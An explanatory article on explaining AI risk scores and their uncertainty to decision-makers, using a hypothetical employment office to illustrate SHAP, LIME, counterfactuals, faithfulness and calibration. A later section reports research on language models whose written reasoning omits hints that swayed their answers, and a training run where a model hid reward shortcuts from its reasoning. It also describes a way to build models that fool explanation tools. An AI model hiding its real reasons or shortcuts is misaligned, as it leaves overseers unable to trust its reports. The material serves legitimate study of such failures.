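# Explaining AI Predictions and Their Uncertainty to Decision-Makers and the Public

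## What happens between an AI prediction and a human decision?

A predictive model uses records of past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. Hospitals use such models to find patients who may be developing sepsis, lenders to estimate who will default, US courts to estimate who will miss a trial date, and employment services to estimate who will stay out of work. Usually a person sees the prediction as a number or a label and still makes the decision. Researchers have tried to work out whether to also show that person an explanation of the prediction, a statement of how uncertain it is, or both. *Explanation* here means information a person can use about why a model gave a particular output or how it works in general.

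Good predictions do not reliably improve outcomes for the people they concern. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that the evidence of improved outcomes is thin and inconsistent. Education is a typical example. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which found weak or no effects. The Georgia trial tested advising and data together, so it cannot show that the predictions alone caused the gain.

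A risk score affects no one until someone acts on it. Raji and colleagues point out that telling a decision-maker the risk of an incident is 80% does not change that risk. They therefore trace the whole path from score to assessment to decision to outcome.

### From score to consequence

A hypothetical employment office has 1,000 jobseekers. Without extra help, 200 of them will still be unemployed after a year, but nobody knows which 200. The office can offer intensive coaching to 100 people. A model estimates each jobseeker's probability of long-term unemployment. One jobseeker, Ana, has an estimated probability of 0.45.

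The figures are made up, but the routine is close to a real one. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment run in 2019 and 2020 at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors must assess every new registrant's risk of being out of work for a year or more. In six job centres, 156 counsellors saw a model's estimate of that risk as a probability and a band (low, medium or high). At three of the centres, they also saw six facts about the person that had raised or lowered the estimate. All the counsellors could keep the model's assessment or replace it with their own.

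In the invented office, the model produces only a score. Raji and colleagues write it as R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected value of an outcome Y for someone with recorded characteristics X. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is a probability, so a score of 0.45 is an estimate that 45 in 100 people with Ana's record would still be unemployed after a year. To judge the estimate, someone needs to know exactly which outcome the model predicts, which facts about Ana it used, whether those facts are current, and how well earlier scores matched what happened.

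Ana's predicted risk of 0.45 is more than double the office's average of 0.20, though it may sound reassuring because it is below even odds. Software often uses a cut-off t and labels a person high-risk when R(X) > t. Ana would be labelled high-risk with a cut-off of 0.40 but not with one of 0.50. To interpret her score, the caseworker needs to know the average risk, the cut-off, and roughly how uncertain the 0.45 is. She also has to consider relevant facts that the model doesn't include, such as Ana's promising interview on Thursday.

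Choosing an action also requires knowing what the office can offer, how many places remain, how Ana compares with the other 999, and what coaching would do for her. The score estimates her risk, not the difference that help would make. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) reports that the employment service of Flanders, in Belgium, has used its scores only to decide whom to contact first. It finds no substantive argument anywhere for reading such scores as estimates of what a support measure achieves. Even providing those estimates may not be enough. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that estimated which programme would help each jobseeker most, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

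A year later, the office can see whether Ana has a job, but not what would have happened if it had decided differently. If she gets coaching and finds work in the spring, the prediction will look like a false alarm, even though the coaching may have helped her find the job. To tell the two apart, the office needs follow-up data and a comparison with similar people it treated differently. Organisations often lack these records. Raji and colleagues note that New York City publishes a great deal about the accuracy of its pretrial risk tool, but not how judges' release decisions shift with the score. The counsellors Wan and colleagues studied never learned how often their own assessments were right.

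### The basic terms

Explanations come in several types. A *feature attribution* shows how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. Ana's might start from the office average of 0.20, add 0.20 for the six months since her last job and 0.10 for her age, and subtract 0.05 for her forklift licence, giving 0.45. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would change the output. For example, the model would have given Ana 0.30 if she had lost her job one month ago instead of six. This describes how the model behaves, but Ana can't act on it because she can't change when she lost her job. An *example-based explanation* shows similar past cases and their outcomes, such as twenty earlier jobseekers with records like Ana's, nine of whom were still out of work after a year.

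Each of those concerns one case, but an explanation can also cover the whole model, for instance by listing the inputs that change scores most across all 1,000 jobseekers. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on people who decide with a model's help, distinguishes information about a prediction from information about a model. How software computes an explanation is a separate question, and so is the explanation's *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computed.

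Ana's 0.45 is also uncertain in two ways. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the outcome, such as whether a nearby warehouse adds a night shift or whether Ana gets on with her interviewer. More records of past jobseekers would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from gaps in the information behind the prediction. If few people in the model's training data resembled Ana, the true rate for people like her might be 0.30 or 0.60, and more data would narrow the range.

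A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the office's model is calibrated, about 45 of every 100 jobseekers who score 0.45 will still be out of work after a year. Ana's outcome alone cannot confirm or refute this, because calibration is a property of many scores taken together. A model that gave every one of the 1,000 jobseekers a score of 0.20 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them.

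The remaining terms describe what people do with the output. *Overreliance* is following a model when it is wrong. Suppose the office sets its cutoff at 0.50, so Ana's score of 0.45 gets the label "not high-risk". Her caseworker knows that Ana's trade has vanished from the town but accepts the label, and Ana is still unemployed a year later. *Underreliance* is rejecting a model when it is right. Suppose the cutoff is 0.40 instead, so Ana is labelled "high-risk". The caseworker rejects the label because Ana makes a good impression, and she is still unemployed a year later. One case proves little about a caseworker because a score of 0.45 is compatible with either outcome, so researchers count these errors over many decisions.

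*Synergy* occurs when a person and a model together achieve a better result than either does alone. Suppose the office judges a method by how many of the 100 coaching places go to people who would otherwise stay unemployed. Caseworkers alone give 45 places to such people, the model alone 60, and caseworkers who see the model's scores 55. The scores help the caseworkers, but synergy would require at least 61, and by this measure the office would do better to follow the model alone.

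### Who wants to know what

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop of 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. Participants repeatedly complained that technical work on explanation does not specify what is being explained, to whom and for what reason. At the time, explanation techniques mostly served developers debugging their own models. In an employment office, at least four other groups also have a claim to an explanation.

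The caseworker wants to know whether to accept the score in Ana's case. An attribution may help, as may a warning that the model's training data included few people like Ana. The caseworker also wants to know how free she is to disagree with the score.

Ana's attribution is nearly useless to the manager, who decides where the cut-off lies, which caseworkers see the score, and what they may do in response. He needs error counts for different groups of jobseekers at each possible cut-off, and evidence on whether coaching works. His choices have already determined much of what will happen by the time a caseworker opens a file. Raji and colleagues give the example of a US state law that requires judges to follow a risk tool's recommendation or record a reason for departing from it.

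Ana is the *affected person*, the person a prediction is about and who bears the consequence of the decision. She wants to know what the office has on file about her, whether it is correct, and what she can do if she thinks the decision is wrong. Finally, the public pays for the office, though most people have no file there. Their questions are more basic, starting with whether the office uses a model at all. Bhatt and colleagues write that people deserve to know when a model plays a part in a decision about them, and one policymaker at their workshop remarked that most people do not know when this happens.

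In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people with little technical background to act as citizens in a small referendum on whether to adopt an algorithmic system, and let them question a researcher for half an hour beforehand. Twelve of them considered a real model that a private company developed to score the job prospects of Austria's unemployed. The public employment agency never ran it live, and privacy objections halted it in 2021. Six of the twelve were personnel counsellors, and the other six were looking for work or had previously done so.

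The twelve participants who discussed the Austrian model asked a great deal about which personal characteristics it considered and why, and about what the agency wanted to achieve with it. A jobseeker wanted to see the results of any analysis about them and asked whether there was a right of appeal. A counsellor wanted to be sure that conversation would still count, since some people open up only at the third or fourth meeting. Questions about training data came mostly in the second 15 minutes, after the researcher had handed out a list of questions drawn from AI practitioners. Across both systems studied, people who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how it worked. The group voted six to five against the Austrian model, with one person declining to vote. Twelve people are too few to show how common any of these concerns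 is, but their questions give designers a reason to check whether people want a chart of feature weights before assuming that everyone does.

The four audiences' needs also overlap. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against inferring what people need from their role, because almost everyone involved wants to know whether a model is biased, and an activist may want to run test cases just as a developer does. A jobseeker who used to be a statistician may well ask Ana's caseworker for the manager's error counts.

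### Where the hope came from

The idea of using explanations to connect models with their users predates current machine learning. Early AI systems followed explicit logical rules and could print the chain of inferences behind a conclusion. Gunning and Aha (2019) recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these printouts did not meet users' needs, because a summary of a system's inner workings does not amount to an explanation. Newer models that learn from data were also difficult to explain because the most accurate ones tended to be the hardest to understand.

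DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made this a funded programme. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agency formulated the plan in 2015, began the research in 2017 and closed the programme in 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. Users were meant to learn why a system had produced one output and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. The aim was for users to trust a system when trust was warranted and not otherwise, and the field still has that aim. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for the field to change course, but still judges it by how well users' trust is calibrated.

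By 2020 there was reason to doubt that explanations achieved this. In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) state the hypothesis that people who can inspect the logic behind a prediction can recognise when the prediction is unfair, nonsensical or otherwise unreliable, so person and model together should outperform either alone. They report that many recent studies did not support it. The experiments they cite had people estimate apartment prices, spot fake hotel reviews, judge toxic comments, predict reoffending or solve artificial tasks. They knew of none in which accuracy improved significantly for any reason other than people deferring more to a model that was already more accurate than they were. In the invented office, caseworkers would move from 45 towards 60 by agreeing with the model more often, which they could do without understanding it.

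Their paper is a short position piece, not a systematic count, so it gives reason for doubt more than it measures the size of an effect. Lai, Carton and Tan suspect that the cause may lie in the kind of task. Some models imitate a skill that people already have, such as recognising a horse in a photograph. Others find patterns in processes that people predict badly, and people may lack the intuitions needed to tell a sound explanation of those patterns from a poor one. Predicting long-term unemployment is a task of the second kind. A caseworker who reads that six months without work added 0.20 to Ana's score has no obvious way of knowing whether it should have added 0.10.

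## How is a prediction explained, and does the explanation match the model?

Ana's caseworker cannot judge whether six months without work should have added 0.20 to the score or only 0.10, which is a question about the labour market. An earlier question is whether the explanation is right that those six months added 0.20 inside the model. The model outputs only the score, 0.45. Separate software produces the breakdown, and whoever sets up that software makes choices that change the breakdown.

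Most explanation software tests a model after it has been trained, without examining its internal workings. It feeds the model altered versions of a case, records the resulting scores and builds an explanation from them. Researchers call these explanations *post-hoc*, and *local* when they concern a single prediction.

### Shapley values

SHAP, the best-known method, comes from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. Lundberg and Lee adapted his formula to machine learning in 2017. SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the model's inputs according to what each contributed.

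In a simpler version of the office's model, Ana differs from a typical jobseeker in only two inputs. She has been unemployed once before, and she has no vocational qualification. The typical jobseeker scores 0.20, the office average. That jobseeker would score 0.30 if they had been unemployed once before, or 0.25 if they instead had no vocational qualification. Ana, who differs in both inputs, scores 0.45.

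Each fact's share of the extra 0.25 depends on which one is added first. If the earlier spell is added first, it contributes 0.10 and the missing qualification contributes 0.15. If the missing qualification is added first, it contributes 0.05 and the earlier spell contributes 0.20. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. The earlier spell therefore gets (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15 and the missing qualification gets (0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10, which sum to 0.25.

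For a model with d inputs, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the value of input j as

φ_j = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every group J of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(J) is the model's average score when the inputs in J keep Ana's values and the other inputs take values from a background set of people. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of J come before j. With two inputs, the fraction is always 1/2.

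The number of groups doubles with each added input, reaching 4,096 with twelve inputs, so software often tries only a sample of them. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used KernelSHAP, a version that fits the attributions to the scores from sampled groups. Explaining one person's prediction with 1,500 groups and 40 people's records as background took about two and a half seconds.

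The attributions always add up to the gap from the average, but the amount assigned to each fact depends on how the formula splits combined effects and on which comparison is used. Ana's two facts add 0.10 and 0.05 on their own, and a further 0.10 only when they occur together. The formula splits that further 0.10 equally, so a caseworker who sees 0.15 and 0.10 can't tell that the combination matters. If Ana is instead compared with a jobseeker who also lacks a qualification and scores 0.25, her missing qualification contributes nothing and her earlier spell contributes 0.20.

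### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case with a formula simple enough to read. For Ana, the software would do the following:

1. Generate several thousand imaginary jobseekers by randomly altering the entries in her record.
2. Run the model on each of them and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the imaginary jobseekers who most resemble her.
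4. Fit a simple weighted sum of the inputs that comes as close as possible to those scores.
5. Report the weights in that sum as the explanation.

These weights are slopes that measure how steeply the score rises near Ana when an input changes, and they need not add up to 0.25. They also depend on how sharply step 3 discounts people unlike her. Ana's two facts have only four possible combinations. If all four count equally, LIME's weights are 0.15 and 0.10, the same as the Shapley values. If the jobseeker who differs from Ana in both facts counts for almost nothing, the weights approach 0.20 and 0.15, although the model is the same.

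LIME directly explains only the fitted formula. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) therefore says that users also need to know how accurately the formula approximates the original model near the case being explained.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for a nearby record that gets a different label. Günther and colleagues write the problem as

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

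where x is Ana's record, c is the label the model gives, and v is the change to the record. With a cut-off of 0.40, Ana is high-risk. With a qualification she would score 0.30, which is below the cut-off, so adding one changes the label. Deleting the earlier spell gives 0.25 and changes it too. Which change is smaller depends on how the programmer measures the distance between two records, and if each fact counts as one step, the search has two equally good answers. In practice the software searches by rules of thumb and may miss the nearest record altogether.

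The 0.30 is the model's output for a record like Ana's with one entry changed, not a forecast of her risk after a training course. The model was trained on records of past jobseekers, among whom those with a qualification presumably found work more often. Their courses may have helped them, or the people who finished a course may have had better health or reliable childcare and would have found work anyway. The records could look the same in both cases, and the model would then give Ana the same score. A nine-month course would also add nine months to the time since her last job, which would raise her predicted risk in the office's full model.

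*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) notes that attribution scores do not imply causality either. If the office gave Ana a counterfactual as advice before comparing similar people who did and did not gain a qualification, it would be promising her an effect that nobody has measured.

### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) gives shallow decision trees and linear models as examples of models that are easier to interpret than deep neural networks. The two-input version of the office's model would fit on a card: start at 0.20, add 0.10 for an earlier spell of unemployment, add 0.05 for a missing qualification, and add another 0.10 if both apply. The card would match the model exactly because it would contain the full calculation. A caseworker could use it to work out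 Ana's 0.45 by hand, see that the combination matters, and calculate any counterfactual.

Rudin argued in 2019, as Günther and colleagues recount, that people should stop using post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Post-hoc methods are attractive because they work with any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. An office can check whether a readable model would be less accurate by fitting a readable model and an opaque one to its own records and comparing their errors. If the readable one misses only a handful more jobseekers in a thousand, the case for the opaque one is weak. But a model with a simple form can still be hard to understand, since nobody can take in a linear formula with 200 inputs, and even a readable model supports no more conclusions about cause than an opaque one.

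### Checking the match

When a model is opaque, there is no known right answer to check an explanation against. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a review of 58 earlier papers, report that this is the biggest obstacle to rigorous evaluation. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense does not solve the problem. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation appears to people. A caseworker who expects age to matter will find an explanation that cites age convincing whether or not the model used age.

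Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They may remove the inputs with the largest attributions and check whether the score changes, although *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* warns that such removal tests have severe limitations. A more basic check is to run the explanation software twice on the same person. LIME generates its imaginary jobseekers at random, so the two runs can give different weights.

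Patel measured how much explanations of the same prediction differ when they are repeated. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed and explained its predictions for the same 120 people several times, changing only the random draws. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP. The ratio may not hold elsewhere because the two methods ran with different settings and amounts of computation, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME on synthetic data.

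Even when the software is stable, SHAP attributions can depend on a detail of data preparation. In the main part of the experiment, Patel grouped ages into bands before passing them to the frozen model. With three bands of equal width, for instance, the model received 29.2 as the age of everyone under 41.3. Across six ways of grouping, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% of people kept the same class but had a large change in their SHAP attribution. The inputs' order of importance hardly changed, and the same three typically stayed on top. In this model, at least, the ranking was safer to rely on than the attribution values.

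Some of that movement was not an error, because the attributions correctly described a record that someone had already altered. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, grouping the ages is exactly equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a person with the grouped age, against background people with grouped ages. A caseworker who knows Ana's real age but not that ages were grouped couldn't tell that the explanation describes an altered record.

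Explanation methods also disagree with one another, and Patel cites research in which practitioners settled these disagreements with ad hoc rules. Ana's two facts show how the methods can disagree without any of them being wrong.

| What the method computes | Earlier spell | No qualification | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add one fact to the typical jobseeker's record | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
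| Remove one fact from Ana's record | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

All six figures correctly describe the same model. But a caseworker who wants to know how far Ana's score would fall if she had a qualification needs the 0.15 in the bottom row. Subtracting the Shapley value from her score gives 0.35, when the model would give 0.30. Only the Shapley figures add up to the gap between her score and the average, and the trade-off is that they don't show how much her score would change if one feature changed.

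Other mismatches do more harm. SHAP and LIME both query the model with patched-together records, some of which describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years' experience. Slack and colleagues, whose work Patel reviews, showed that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on realistic records but not on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look harmless. Even without such intent, explanations that match the model well on average can match it poorly for some people. Cresswell cites a study of neural networks in which post-hoc explanations quite commonly matched the model better for some groups than for others. The office's manager would need to test faithfulness separately for each group, just as he needs error counts for each.

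### What an exact attribution leaves open

Günther and colleagues ask what a person could conclude about the model from an explanation if the software computes Shapley values exactly and nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Many different models could have given Ana 0.45, and her explanation rules out some of them. They call an explanation *informative* only if the remaining models are more restricted in how they could label other people. Formally, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample of cases, the remaining models can produce fewer different sets of labels than were possible before the explanation.

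This is hard to achieve because different models can produce the same explanation. In an alternative to the office's model, an earlier spell always adds 0.15 and a missing qualification always adds 0.10, with nothing extra for the combination. Ana scores 0.45 in both models, with the same Shapley values of 0.15 and 0.10, so nobody could tell from her explanation which model the office runs. With a qualification, however, she would score 0.30 in the office's model and 0.35 in the alternative. A jobseeker who lacks only a qualification scores 0.25 in the office's model and 0.30 in the alternative.

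Günther and colleagues prove that if a person knows only that a model is a decision tree of unknown depth, exact SHAP values for one case do not narrow down how the model might label others. They prove a similar result for counterfactual explanations when the person knows only that the model's score varies smoothly with the inputs. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not solve the problem.

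Explanations can tell people more when they also know certain facts about the model. SHAP values become informative if the model is a tree with a small maximum depth, and counterfactuals do if there is a limit on how much the score can differ between similar records. An office could therefore make its explanations more useful by publishing such a limit with them. The proofs concern what a person can conclude with certainty, so they do not show that a typical attribution misleads. A developer looking for a bug can use an attribution to decide what to check in the model. Ana might want to cite hers in an appeal, but she can't check it because she has no access to the model.

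### Error ranges for attributions

An attribution is an estimate, so it can have an error range. According to *φ-Table* (2025), attributions can vary with the random alterations the software draws, the people in the background set and the particular model that training happened to produce. In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, a review of 92 papers, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) count the explanation method as a source of uncertainty, along with the data, the model and the person deciding. They find that researchers have mostly studied these sources separately.

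The office can rerun the explanation software with new random draws to see how much of the variation comes from those draws. It can also refit the model many times on resampled records, computing Ana's attributions each time, to see how much comes from training. Suppose that in 95 of 100 refits her earlier spell gets between 0.11 and 0.19, and her missing qualification gets between −0.02 and 0.22. The caseworker can then be fairly confident that the earlier spell raises Ana's score. She should not say the same of the missing qualification, because a slightly different set of past jobseekers could have produced a model in which it made no difference. If she had seen only the single figures, 0.15 and 0.10, she would have treated both reasons as equally reliable.

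*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each attribution as an interval to separate robust claims about an input's importance from fragile ones, and compares the intervals with the variation that retraining produces. Other methods are more useful to the manager than to the caseworker. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for an input's average importance over all cases. With enough jobseekers, that interval could be very narrow while Ana's own attribution remained uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) computes case-specific ranges for whole types of data, such as images or text. It also cites a 2023 method that computes such ranges for single inputs, with a guarantee that holds only on average.

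An explanation can have a narrow range and still not match the model. Software that attributed every score to age would give the same answer on every run, even if the model used other inputs. The ranges also do not show how uncertain the prediction of 0.45 is, because they only describe how 0.45 is divided among the inputs.

### Explanations written by language models

An office could use a language model to explain Ana's score in two ways. It could keep the existing model to compute the score and use the language model only to turn the Shapley values into sentences, which anyone can check against the values. Or it could have the language model assess Ana's file itself and then generate reasons for its assessment. There would be no Shapley values to check those reasons against, and even if they read fluently, they may not describe the computation that led to the assessment.

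Researchers test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a cue that favours a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the cue. An equivalent test in the employment office would add a former caseworker's opinion to Ana's file. If the assessment changed and the stated reasons still mentioned only her qualification, the explanation would have left out the opinion that changed it.

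*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran such a test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and the percentages depend on the scoring. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. More important for someone in the caseworker's position, Young's keyword search found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so people who see only the answer get a less complete account.

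Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a large network. In their tests of three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, many of the answers changed, so the written reasoning had influenced those answers.

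They also sampled many explanations for each question to see whether any mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, extra attempts hardly helped. This is a fair correction to the claim that written reasoning is worthless as evidence. But a caseworker reads only one explanation, and one that omits the deciding factor is a poor guide even if every sentence in it is true.

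Training can make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The report tracks shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high training score without properly doing the task. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

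In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant once the reasoning was no longer visible, which Google treats as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and separate from any production model. If an employment office penalised its language model for citing a jobseeker's age, the model might similarly stop mentioning age but continue to use it.

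## How can a model's uncertainty be measured and used in a decision?

Ana's caseworker could have a faithful explanation of her 0.45 score and still not know whether 45 in 100 people with that score stay out of work. The office can check by comparing past scores with what later happened to the people who received them. If the scores match the outcomes, the office can use them to decide when coaching is worth paying for.

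### Checking the probabilities

Suppose the office scored 1,000 jobseekers in an earlier year, before it offered coaching, and now knows who was still unemployed twelve months later. It groups them by score and compares each group's average score with the share who were still unemployed.

| Score | People | Average score | Share still unemployed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.15 | 600 | 0.08 | 0.10 (60 people) | 0.02 |
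| 0.15 to 0.50 | 300 | 0.25 | 0.25 (75 people) | 0 |
| Above 0.50 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.65 (65 people) | 0.12 |

Although the average score of 0.20 matches the overall share who stayed unemployed (200 people), the model is overconfident at both ends, with low scores that are too low and high scores that are too high. A *reliability diagram* plots the same comparison, with the average score on one axis and the observed share on the other, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

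Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a summary figure called expected calibration error. They compare a network's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right. For a risk score like the office's, the equivalent is

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |observed share in group m − average score in group m|

where n_m is the number of people in group m and n is the total. For the table, this gives 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.024. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest single gap, here 0.12.

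Both figures depend on where the office draws the lines between groups. Ana's middle group has no gap, but it covers scores from 0.15 to 0.50. People with scores near 0.45 might stay unemployed more often than predicted and people near 0.20 less often, and the two errors would cancel. Narrower groups avoid this but contain few people. If 20 people scored about 0.45 and the model is calibrated, about 9 of them should stay unemployed, but any number from 5 to 13 would be unsurprising.

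A model that gave everyone a probability of 0.20 would have a calibration error of zero, so the office also needs a measure that reflects how well a model separates people at higher risk from those at lower risk. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for someone still unemployed and 0 for anyone else. A lower score is better. The constant model scores 0.16. The model in the table would score about 0.135 if it gave everyone in a group the group's average predicted probability, so it is the better model despite its worse calibration.

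### Why raw network scores mislead

A neural network's last layer produces a number for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to one. As Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, nothing in the formula makes the resulting numbers match observed frequencies, even though they look like probabilities.

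When Guo and colleagues tested image classifiers, a 5-layer network of an older design was about as confident as it was accurate, while a 110-layer network was much more confident than accurate. They attribute this to training, which scores a network by the probability it gives to the right answer. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still improve its score by becoming more confident, and it is then too confident about new cases. Calibration was worse in bigger networks and in those trained with weaker penalties on large weights, though Guo and colleagues do not claim that these factors caused the difference.

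Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw numbers by a constant T. The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit the outcomes in records held back from training. In a yes-or-no task, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a raw number of 2.94. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.47, which lowers the probability to 0.81. This T moves every probability towards 0.5, but the model still ranks people in the same order.

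It is no longer safe to assume that a model is overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image networks tend to be underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older network was right 81.8% of the time with a calibration error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these calibration errors to 0.016 and 0.021. On badly corrupted images, however, it increased another new network's calibration error by 0.034. An office therefore has to use its own records to find out whether its model is overconfident or underconfident, and check again when its jobseekers change.

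### When a probability is high enough to act on

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for turning a probability into a decision. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it to a 1922 work by Ångström. The paper's example is ice on a road, where someone can either pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L.

Let p be the probability that Ana will still be unemployed after a year without help. If the office does not coach her, its expected loss is p × L. If it does, it pays C whatever happens. Coaching is the cheaper choice when

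C < p × L, which means p > C / L

If coaching costs €1,000 and would prevent a loss of €4,000, it is worth giving when the probability of that loss is above 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25. Ana's probability is 0.45, so her expected loss is 0.45 × €4,000 = €1,800, and coaching her saves €1,800 − €1,000 = €800 on average.

The threshold for acting can be far below 0.5. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which a user should take whenever the probability of the loss exceeds 0.1. Most such precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. Likewise, coaching people at a probability of 0.25 would still be a reasonable decision, even though three out of four of them would have found work anyway.

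The rule assumes that coaching always works. If coaching helped only half of those who would otherwise stay unemployed, it would avert an average of €2,000 in costs for each of them. The threshold would rise to 0.50, and Ana would fall below it. The rule also assumes unlimited places. It is applied to each jobseeker separately, so it gives no way to choose among 250 people above the threshold when there are 100 places. Finally, it assumes that the euro figures include everything that matters about a year without work.

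Calibration matters most near the threshold. Someone who scores 0.22 but belongs to a group whose true rate is 0.30 misses out on coaching that would have saved €200 on average, whereas someone who scores 0.77 when the true rate is 0.65 gets coaching either way. The expected calibration error reflects the size of these gaps but not whether they change the decision. Hullman and colleagues note that it does set an upper limit, though a loose one, on what a decision-maker can lose by trusting the scores.

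The office can instead calculate how much money the rule would have saved. Suppose 250 of the earlier 1,000 jobseekers scored above 0.25, and 110 of these stayed unemployed. Coaching would have saved €3,000 net for each of the 110 and wasted €1,000 on each of the other 140, for a total gain of €190,000. Coaching all 1,000 would have lost €200,000. *Decision curve analysis* repeats this kind of calculation over a range of thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which reviews 32 measures, recommends that developers always report a measure of this kind together with a calibration plot.

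Even a calibrated probability may be the wrong one to use when a caseworker knows more than the model. Suppose 100 people score 0.45 and 45 of them stay unemployed, so the model is perfectly calibrated for this group. Forty of the 100 have a promising interview lined up, and 8 of those 40 stay unemployed, compared with 37 of the other 60. Ana has such an interview on Thursday, so her caseworker should use 8 in 40, or 0.20, which is below the threshold. Hullman and colleagues make the general point that calibration covers only the information the model has, and that organisations often keep a person in charge because they expect that person to know more.

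### Building a prediction set

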